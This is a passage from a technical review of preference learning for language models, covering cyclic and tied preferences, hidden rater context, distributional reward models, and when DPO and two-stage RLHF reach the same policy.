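In the 0.7 cycle, a is 0.2. If all the samples come from the current policy and the reference is fixed, the policy oscillates when β is below about 0.12. If the reference instead follows the policy with α = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.26. A slight excess of B in one round favors A in the next, which then favors C, and the cycle repeats. A larger β, a reference that moves less, and some samples from a fixed source help prevent the oscillation.

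When preferences have no cycles, the policy can collapse to a single response. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens if preferences are strongly transitive (in a slightly stricter sense than before) and the reference model is always the latest policy. They find similar behaviour for DPO. These results concern a formula applied to a short list of responses, and a language model that generalises across prompts might behave differently. Still, the advice to keep some fixed data and a fixed reference seems easy to follow.

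### How common are cycles?

The evidence that cyclic preferences are possible is much stronger than the evidence about how often they occur in language-model data. Okahara and colleagues cite cycles in animal dominance contests, competitive games and human judgements. They describe two common explanations. The group may include individuals with different rankings (discussed in the next section), or the options may differ in several respects whose importance varies between comparisons.

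Chen and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored 35,331 responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked one attribute at random and used the sigmoid to turn the difference in scores into a preference probability. After filtering, this gave 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The random change of attribute created the cycles, so their share of about 2% doesn't estimate how often people have cyclic preferences. In simulations over these sets, a more mobile reference or a weaker penalty generally led to larger oscillations in the cyclic sets and more concentrated policies in the transitive ones.

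To measure cycles directly, researchers would need raters or AI judges to compare all three pairs among three responses by one overall standard, and would have to allow for cycles that arise by chance. If three responses are equally good and the judgements are independent, 25% of triples will show a cycle. Bradley-Terry never predicts a higher rate, whatever the scores, so a rate well above 25% would be evidence against it. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7, 37% of triples will show a cycle. A rate below 25% is harder to interpret, because the sample could contain a few strongly cyclic triples and many clear-cut ones. Repeated judgements of the same triple would distinguish the two kinds, but they are expensive.

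### Training without a single score

If preferences don't come from scores, one response is to stop fitting scores. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats training as a game between two policies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, state the objective of this family of methods as

max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

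where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists because the game is symmetric. In the 0.7 cycle it answers A, B and C equally often, which is also what DPO gives with equal sampling and a uniform reference. The difference is that the Nash solution doesn't depend on which pairs the developers happened to compare, provided they know the preference probabilities.

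In the example with a narrow Condorcet winner, the unpenalised Nash policy always answers A, because it protects against the worst opponent and B loses to A 51% of the time. This is a drawback for developers who would rather have B's 99% win rate against C. Developers who use a Nash policy also give up having a reusable reward for each response, because how good a response is now depends on its opponent. They also have to solve a game, which is harder than maximising a fixed objective.

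A game like this needs a model of preferences between pairs of responses. The obvious design is a language model that reads both responses and predicts which one raters would choose. It can represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, and the prediction often depends on which response comes first. Zhang and colleagues propose the general preference model, which needs less computation because it reads each response once and outputs a vector instead of a score. A fixed formula then turns any two vectors into the log-odds that raters prefer the first response to the second, and swapping the responses reverses the sign.

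In the simplest case, each response is an angle θ on a circle, and the log-odds of i over j are

s(i ≻ j) = c · sin(θ_i − θ_j)

where c sets the strength of the preferences. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart makes each beat the next by the same amount, and c = 0.98 gives the 0.7 cycle exactly. With enough dimensions, the vectors can represent any set of pairwise log-odds. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which each vector has two components, the score and a constant.

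Zhang and colleagues tested their model on preference cycles they built from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model correctly predicted 100% of preferences in all four cyclic datasets, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. The Bradley-Terry model was bound to fail because no set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons right in a three-way cycle. The test shows that the vectors in Zhang and colleagues' model can learn cycles when the data are full of them.

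The results on ordinary data are more mixed. On RewardBench, which tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning, the best version of the general preference model scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter base. Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train Llama 3 8B over three rounds, with two training methods. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the policies trained with general preference models won more often before a correction for length, but after it they did worse than the Bradley-Terry ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Their responses were longer throughout, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969, so much of the apparent gain probably came from length.

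### Is the right order enough?

Another reply to doubts about Bradley-Terry, from Sun and Shen, is that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They assume that each response has a true reward and that raters choose correctly more often as the gap between rewards grows. Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's model and many others satisfy these assumptions. If raters also seldom make mistakes, a model that agrees with nearly all the labels must agree with the true order on most pairs.

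The binary classifier proposed as an alternative to Bradley-Terry ignores how responses were paired. It learns to predict 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every rejected one, and its log-odds serve as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response wins against its opponents in the dataset, so when responses are sampled at random from μ, it ranks them by the same win rate as Bradley-Terry does. Its ranking therefore also depends on the choice of opponents. In the 0.7 cycle with only A–B and B–C comparisons, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the classifier ranks C last even though C beats A.

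Sun and Shen tested more than 12,000 experimental setups, varying the language model, the dataset, how responses were sampled, the level of label noise, the number of labels and the type of reward model. They used strong existing reward models in place of human raters. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured the improvement in the true reward. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, especially with noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

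None of this tests what happens when preferences break the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated raters chose according to a true reward with sigmoid noise, so they followed the model exactly, apart from a constant that set their accuracy. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how the two methods learn from limited, noisy data. The argument from order is sound where a true order exists, but it doesn't cover cyclic preferences. The misspelling example also shows how a fitted reward can rank responses correctly while getting the size of the differences between them wrong. DPO would pass those errors on to the policy.

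Sun and Shen also had the simulated raters compare responses to different prompts, and the resulting reward models were better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality, since random responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward and are easier to label correctly. Cross-prompt comparisons would also identify the prompt-level shifts discussed earlier, if raters can make sense of them. A reward model can easily score a poem against a proof, but it is much less clear that a person could judge which is better.

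### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, where a rater can't choose between two responses. Developers often drop tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 developers discarded pairs with similar responses, and that the Qwen2 developers kept only the most and least preferred of several samples.

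Two old extensions of Bradley-Terry give ties a probability. The statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that raters declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, log ν. In terms of the strengths s, this gives

P(i ≻ j) = s_i / (s_i + ν s_j) = σ(r_i − r_j − log ν)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

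P(i ≻ j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + 2ν √(s_i s_j))

Chen, Yang and colleagues set ν to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and 1 in Davidson's, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The table shows the predictions when response i's reward is higher by 1.

| Model | i wins | Tie | j wins | Odds of i over j without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 73% | – | 27% | 2.7 |
| Rao-Kupper | 48% | 42% | 11% | 4.4 |
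| Davidson | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.7 |

The last column shows when dropping ties is harmless. If raters follow Davidson's model, the remaining choices fit Bradley-Terry with the correct gap. If they follow Rao-Kupper, the remaining choices are too one-sided, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 1.47 instead of 1. Dropping ties also removes links between similar responses from the comparison graph, which leaves less information about how those responses rank.

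Both models work with DPO, because the formula that expresses a reward in terms of a policy comes from the KL-penalised objective and doesn't assume Bradley-Terry. The only change is to put the difference in implicit rewards into one of these models instead of Bradley-Terry. Training then moves the two implicit rewards closer together for tied pairs and further apart for clear preferences.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of ties on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version marked as chosen, performance fell at nearly every level of KL divergence and the policies stayed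 closer to the reference model. The theory predicts this, because a preference probability of 0.5 requires equal implicit rewards, which means keeping the reference model's odds between the two responses. With the two extended models, adding labelled ties did not cause this loss of performance.

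## What is learned when raters disagree with one another?

A preference dataset usually records which response a rater preferred, but not who the rater was or what they had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example. Another arises when developers merge data labelled under different instructions, as in HH-RLHF, where some labels mark the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A rater's momentary impression also counts, so Thurstone's noise is a special case of hidden context.

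The main example in "Distributional Preference Learning" is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. For the other 20%, that information may determine whether they can afford to go. The pooled comparisons favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention it.

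### Ranking by average win rate

When developers draw pairs of responses uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this still holds when choices depend on hidden context. They call the win rate a Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

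| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A wins a majority against either rival, but B has the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that raters choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy answers B about 95% of the time. If developers left C out of the comparisons, the policy would answer A 98% of the time. The choice between A and B therefore depends on C, which nobody ranks first, even though each rater is consistent and the majority preferences contain no cycle.

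Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would come first. A would still come first if only slightly more than a third of them did this. Few paid raters would bother, but organised groups of users rating a chatbot's answers might.

### Strength of feeling

One natural way to combine people's preferences is to average their utilities, where a response's utility to a person is a number representing how much they value it. The rankings in the example don't determine this average. Both rows of the next table produce the same choices.

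| Majority's utilities for A, B, C | Minority's utilities for A, B, C | Mean utilities of A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.4, 0.4 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 6.0, 1.4, 0.4 |

In the first row B is best on average, and in the second A is best by a wide margin. No method that uses only the choices can identify the best response in both rows, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The second row also shows that the Bradley-Terry fit can rank the wrong response first even when the majority agrees with the mean utilities on every pair.

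The difference arises because their formula for the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of all responses that the person ranks below it, then averages these shares over people. Two people who rank the same response first therefore contribute the same amount, even if one desperately needs it and the other only mildly prefers it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is a for every rater. From 0.8 up, the utility is 2a for half the raters and zero for the other half, so the mean is still a. But the average win rate drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the raters rank the option at the bottom. The learned scores closely followed the win rate rather than the mean.

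If raters make mistakes at the rates Bradley-Terry assumes, those rates carry some information about how strong their preferences are, but pooling the raters still distorts it. Suppose half the raters value one response 10 more than another and half value it 1 less. The mean gap is 4.5, but raters choose the first response 63% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.55 in a single Bradley-Terry model. The sigmoid is nearly flat at 10, so a very strong preference raises the average choice rate little more than a fairly strong one. *The Sign Estimator*, an ICML paper, also finds that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

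*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the same distortion affects DPO, whose policy also follows the Borda count, and that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. The formula linking the optimal policy to the reward still holds for the average reward, but the policy's log-ratios then give only the average reward gap between two responses. The probability of a choice also depends on how that gap varies between people.

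### Populations that look the same

Comparisons between two responses can hide disagreement among raters. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, each response beats each of the others half the time. Raters who are indifferent between all three and choose at random would produce the same data.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for raters who each follow Bradley-Terry. If half the raters have a gap of d between two responses and the other half have −d, the probability of choosing the first response is

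½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

whatever d is, because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). In any population, replacing an indifferent group with two equal groups of opposite tastes leaves every pairwise probability unchanged. DPO would keep the reference model's odds between the three responses. This is a sensible result for indifferent raters, but half of a divided population would much rather have A and the other half C.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity. When raters must pick one of two responses, an even split could reflect lasting differences among the raters, answers such as "neither" that they could not give, or both.

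Asking each rater to choose the best of three responses distinguishes the divided population from the indifferent one. Indifferent raters choose B a third of the time. If the divided raters assign A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, or the reverse, they choose B only 12% of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and others. The result assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style, with weights that vary between raters. Given unlimited raters, it is then enough for each rater to pick a favourite once from at least three responses, without ranking the rest, to identify the whole distribution of weights. The features must vary enough, the weights must be unrelated to which responses a rater sees, and the distribution of weights can't have very heavy tails. *Learning Correlated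 Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which a rater's scores for different responses can be correlated. Pairwise comparisons are not enough to recover the means and correlations in that model, but best-of-three choices are.

Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that three-way choices are necessary applies only to data with too few comparisons from each rater. If developers know which answers came from the same person, they can learn more from pairs. In the divided population, a rater who chooses A over B will probably also choose B over C, whereas an indifferent rater's two choices are unrelated. To recover each person's weights exactly, however, developers need comparisons from that person that vary in as many independent ways as there are weights. That is feasible for three or four features but not for a realistic reward model.

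### One policy for each type of rater

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, which assumes that raters belong to a small number of hidden types and trains a policy for each. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with unrecorded groups, which alternates two steps:

- For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the rater's choices.
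- Train each policy with the DPO loss, weighting every rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that type.

For instance, suppose there are two equally common types of rater, and a rater has made three choices. If the first type's policy gave each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second type's gave each 0.4, the rater belongs to the first type with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.4³), or 89%. With a single choice, the probability would be only 67%, so the method works better when each rater has labelled many pairs.

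The first test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people, drew each person's answers to 32 questions according to how often people in their country gave each answer, and paired each answer with a random rejected option. For each country, they evaluated whichever trained policy suited it best. EM-DPO's average gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected answers was larger than plain DPO's for all four countries, for example 1.62 against 1.19 for Pakistan. Its average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 73.5% against 73.0%, and plain DPO was more accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. These results are weak evidence that separating the types improved predictions, because choosing the best of several policies for each country favours EM-DPO.

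The second test had three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated person made just one choice.

| Method | Accuracy for personality 1 | Accuracy for its opposite | Accuracy for personality 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

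Three-way choices helped with the opposites, as the theory predicts, but still did far worse than a method that was given everyone's personality and more data. Some of the improvement may have come from the fact that a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two.

Developers who want one policy for everyone can minimise the largest regret among the types, where a type's regret is the reward it loses compared with having its own policy. Training gives more weight to whichever types are doing worst. In the opinion test, the worst-off type's regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under plain DPO. With the artificial personalities, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14 under plain DPO.

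MixDPO changes the loss less drastically. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), it averages the preference probability over a learned distribution of raters' sensitivities, to account for some raters choosing more decisively than others.

### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model keeps a single model but gives each response a range of scores. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

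Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

One version is Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for each response. Another outputs probabilities for a fixed list of scores. The spread in a response's estimated value is meant to show how much that value depends on hidden context, so it shouldn't vanish with more data.

Both versions were trained on HH-RLHF with no indication of which labels concerned helpfulness and which concerned harmlessness. In the first version, differences between mean scores accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone and 53% on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture suggests that the models' scores reflected the conflict between the two instructions.

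They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A reward model fails on a prompt if it scores the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious variants score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so a response with a high average but a wide spread gets a low score.

| Reward model | Labels used | Jailbreak failures | Accuracy on helpfulness |
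| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious scoring, the distributional models failed more often than the standard one. The gain came from penalising responses on which the two instructions conflict. This helps against jailbreaks but could also penalise any answer that a minority dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward models but didn't train policies on them.

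Models that estimate a mean and a spread for each response's score have the identification problem too. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, each pair splits the raters evenly, so equal means fit the data perfectly whatever the spreads are. These models also treat the scores of two responses as independent, although a rater who values safety will apply that standard to both.

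### The case for one pooled reward

A single pooled reward is sometimes the right choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by mean utility if people's departures from the mean are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution assumption because people disagree about the grant much more than about most other content.

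Most developers also have to serve many users with one policy. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that the best objective for such a policy is the average reward across user types. A single reward is therefore a sensible target, but it is hard to estimate without knowing who the raters are. The paper finds that even minimal information about them helps, and that feedback from every user type on each comparison is enough to learn the optimal policy.

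The Borda count also has advantages over averaging utilities. Averaging requires a common scale, and it isn't clear how to check that one person's 10 means the same as another's. It also gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. A Borda count limits each person's influence. Splitting raters into types has drawbacks too, since each policy learns from less data and someone has to decide which policy a new user gets. The gain in accuracy was small in the opinion test, so pooling seems a reasonable default unless developers have evidence of a serious split.

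### When the hidden context is an event

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the right probabilities are known. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object it shouldn't touch, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters predicts which of 12 outcomes will follow. The outcome depends on friction, delay and position errors that the model can't see. Shi and colleagues ran 80 combinations of these factors for each situation to get exact outcome frequencies. They first trained the model to match those frequencies, and its hazard probability estimates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

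They then continued training on comparisons. For each one, the simulator drew a real outcome, and a judge picked whichever of two candidates was closer to it. The loss applied Bradley-Terry to the model's own probabilities, which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference model. The real outcome is the hidden context, the same role a rater's identity plays.

A simplified version shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the cube is equally likely to land on the left or the right and never lands in the middle. When it lands on the left, the judge ranks the outcomes left, middle, right. When it lands on the right, the judge ranks them right, middle, left. As in the evenly divided population, every outcome wins half its comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives each a probability of one third, even though the cube never lands in the middle.

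In the experiment, Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 runs produced. These outcomes had 0.8 points before training. More comparisons didn't help, because the error is present even at the minimum of the loss, which Shi and colleagues had calculated in advance. Training on the same comparisons with another loss, which used the judge's rule to calculate how likely each label was under each possible outcome, kept the figure below 1.4 points. In the simplified version, that rule would show that the middle never occurs, because an outcome in the middle would make "middle" beat both sides. Knowing how hidden context produces choices can therefore resolve ambiguity in the comparisons.

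The effect on the robot's decisions depended on which events received the misplaced probability. Some of it went to physically impossible events that counted as hazards, so the model overestimated danger. With a safety threshold chosen before the comparison training, the robot wrongly refused to push in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. It scored an average of 3.2 points less per decision than with a training loss that included the judge's rule, on a scale where a successful push earns 100 points and a hazard loses 300. Choosing a new threshold removed this shortfall but required the true frequencies. When Shi and colleagues excluded the impossible events, about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced, but the average shortfall fell below 1 point.

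The study used one model, one judge and one simulated task, and didn't test other values of β or a trained reference model. Chatbot developers don't usually want a response's probability to equal an event's frequency, so the distortion matters mainly for models that make predictions. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can converge on the Bradley-Terry optimum even when it starts from accurate probabilities.

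### Disagreement within one model

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, but even a single model's choices can look like those of a mixed population, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four prompt wordings.

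They first tested whether any single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain the choices, by measuring how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every combination of model and task, no such ranking could explain them, and significant departures remained when they held the wording and order fixed. They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and its own rate of choosing at random.

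The effective number of orderings counts an ordering for less if it explains few of the choices. On the car dilemmas, it ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers. In the human answers, the ordering with the most weight (59%) favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the 59% ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

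Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra orderings were just fitting noise by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as single-ordering models in most cases. Its gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

A model whose answers fit several orderings does not necessarily have several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B judged city sizes, Denver ranked third in two components of the mixture model, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the largest component. Denver is actually 19th, so these components look like inconsistent mistakes. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ordering was enough for the mixture model, even though the transitivity test had found departures from transitivity almost everywhere. Something else,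 perhaps correlated noise, must account for the departures in those cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings, and that they have no independent evidence that the components correspond to anything inside the models.

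## Does training on pairs directly give the same model as fitting a reward first?

In the toy case, with unlimited comparisons from raters who follow Bradley-Terry, DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy. They agree because the reward model can assign any three scores and the policy can assign any three probabilities. Neural networks are limited in the scores and probabilities they can represent, so the two methods can produce different policies from identical data.

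### Conditions for equivalence

RLHF minimises a pairwise loss over reward functions, and DPO minimises the same loss over policies. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions and every stage of training reaches its optimum. When training uses a reference model, their proof also assumes that the network can represent the best unrestricted policy.

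The result holds for a dataset of any size, and it doesn't require raters to follow Bradley-Terry. If preferences form a cycle, both methods fit the same wrong scores.

Real training rarely meets these conditions. Even when the reward model and the policy have about the same capacity, the reward model computes a single score from the finished response, while the implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over tokens. The two networks may also differ in size, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT, which combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. When each pair has only one judgement, the best-fitting reward gaps can be infinite, so there may be no optimum.

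### When the policy can't express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider raters who follow Bradley-Terry exactly and a policy too limited to express their rewards. They prove that DPO then finds the reward, among those the policy can express, whose predicted choices are closest to the raters', with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. Pukdee and colleagues found the same rule for preferences that don't fit Bradley-Terry, whereas here the mismatch comes from the policy's limits.

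The paper's example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, which are the toy case's rewards with 1 added to each. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 2.00. Raising θ favours A over B and lowering it favours B over A, but no value of θ makes both A and B more likely than C.

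The implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by βθ. If raters compare only A and C, DPO sets this gap equal to the true gap of 1, which gives θ = 1 when β = 1. The policy becomes about (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), and the expected true reward falls to 1.85. B loses most of its probability although it is the best response and no rater rejected it.

The RLHF objective moves θ in the opposite direction. Near the start, a small increase in θ raises A's probability by a third of that amount and lowers B's by the same, so the expected reward changes at a rate of (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3. The KL penalty has zero slope at the start, so a small decrease in θ improves the objective. With β = 1, the best value of θ is about −1.

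The table gives the results for several sets of comparisons. The last column is the expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Training | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, A–C only | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
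| DPO, A–B only | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, B–C only | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

The A–C row doesn't compare the two methods fairly, because those comparisons alone would give a reward model no information about B either. Suppose instead that 98% of the comparisons are between A and C, 1% are between A and B, and 1% are between B and C. With unlimited data, a reward model with a separate score for each response would recover all the reward gaps, but DPO would still end at θ = 0.91, with an expected reward of 1.85.

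This failure requires lopsided data. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction only when A–C makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons. Sampling both responses from the uniform starting policy would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would improve the policy.

The example also shows that implicit rewards can poorly reflect what the raters wanted. After training on A–C alone, the implicit rewards for A, B and C are 0.69, −1.31 and −0.31, which puts B last. Even the RLHF policy, which was trained on the true rewards, has implicit rewards that rank C above A.

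It is less clear how often this happens to language models. Gopalan and colleagues argue that a network typically can't represent the true reward because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. This is strictly true, but a model with billions of parameters can probably fit a few hundred thousand training pairs almost perfectly. The problem seems more serious when developers train only a small part of the network.

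### Adding free variables to DPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, based on how RLHF behaves when β is large and the policy stays close to its starting point. In their example, the RLHF solution is then approximately θ = −1/(2β). It depends only on the gap between A's and B's rewards, because θ can only shift probability between A and B. Adding the same amount to both rewards, or any amount to C's, leaves the solution unchanged.

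For a general network, two reward functions lead to the same solution if their difference, δ, satisfies

E[δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y | x)] = 0

where the expectation is over prompts and the reference model's responses. In other words, δ has no effect on how the expected reward changes as the parameters start to move. Prompt-level shifts satisfy this condition, and for a limited policy so do many other changes.

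AuxDPO adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, and restricts these numbers to changes that RLHF would ignore. In the example, A and B must share one value, a, and C can have its own, c. The gaps between A and B, and between A and C, then have to satisfy

2βθ = −1 and βθ + a − c = 1

The first equation gives θ = −1/(2β), however many times raters compared each pair. The second gives a − c = 1.5, which also fits the gap between B and C. At β = 1 the policy has θ = −0.5, which is in the right direction but falls short of the true optimum of −1 because the approximation assumes a larger β. AuxDPO still needs some comparisons that involve B, because with A–C comparisons alone, a and c could account for the whole gap and θ would be undetermined.

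The version for large models follows this theory only loosely. When a network has more trainable parameters than the dataset has responses, the condition on δ usually has no exact solution except zero, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. This version therefore replaces the condition with a penalty, calculated one batch at a time, and keeps δ from shrinking to zero.

The measured gains from AuxDPO are nonetheless large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO, while the better of the two other methods they tried reached 32.6%. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also beat DPO at telling chosen from rejected responses in all 12 combinations of three models,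 two benchmarks and two kinds of training data.

These experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF solution. AuxDPO also improved results when every parameter was trainable, which is when a limited policy should matter least. Part of the improvement may therefore come from something else, such as the extra variables absorbing noisy labels.

### Why a separate reward might help

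Swamy and colleagues found that fitting a reward model first helped, which is puzzling given the equivalence theorem. A reward model can't contain any information about the raters that isn't in their comparisons, and sampling more responses from the policy doesn't add any.

They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for the policy stage of both methods so that the optimiser would be the same. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the two-stage version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, and sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy. The highest-scoring summary became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. Both versions used the same hyperparameters.

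The two-stage version won more often with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved policies that had already finished offline DPO, even though it used no new human labels. A second pass of offline DPO didn't close the gap, so the extra training steps don't explain it. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller fractions of the dataset.

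They then tested several possible explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results, though more generated pairs should have helped more if they worked by making optimisation easier. The advantage also persisted with a narrow dataset, even when all the training responses came from the SFT model, which counts against the explanation that reward models just benefit more from varied data.

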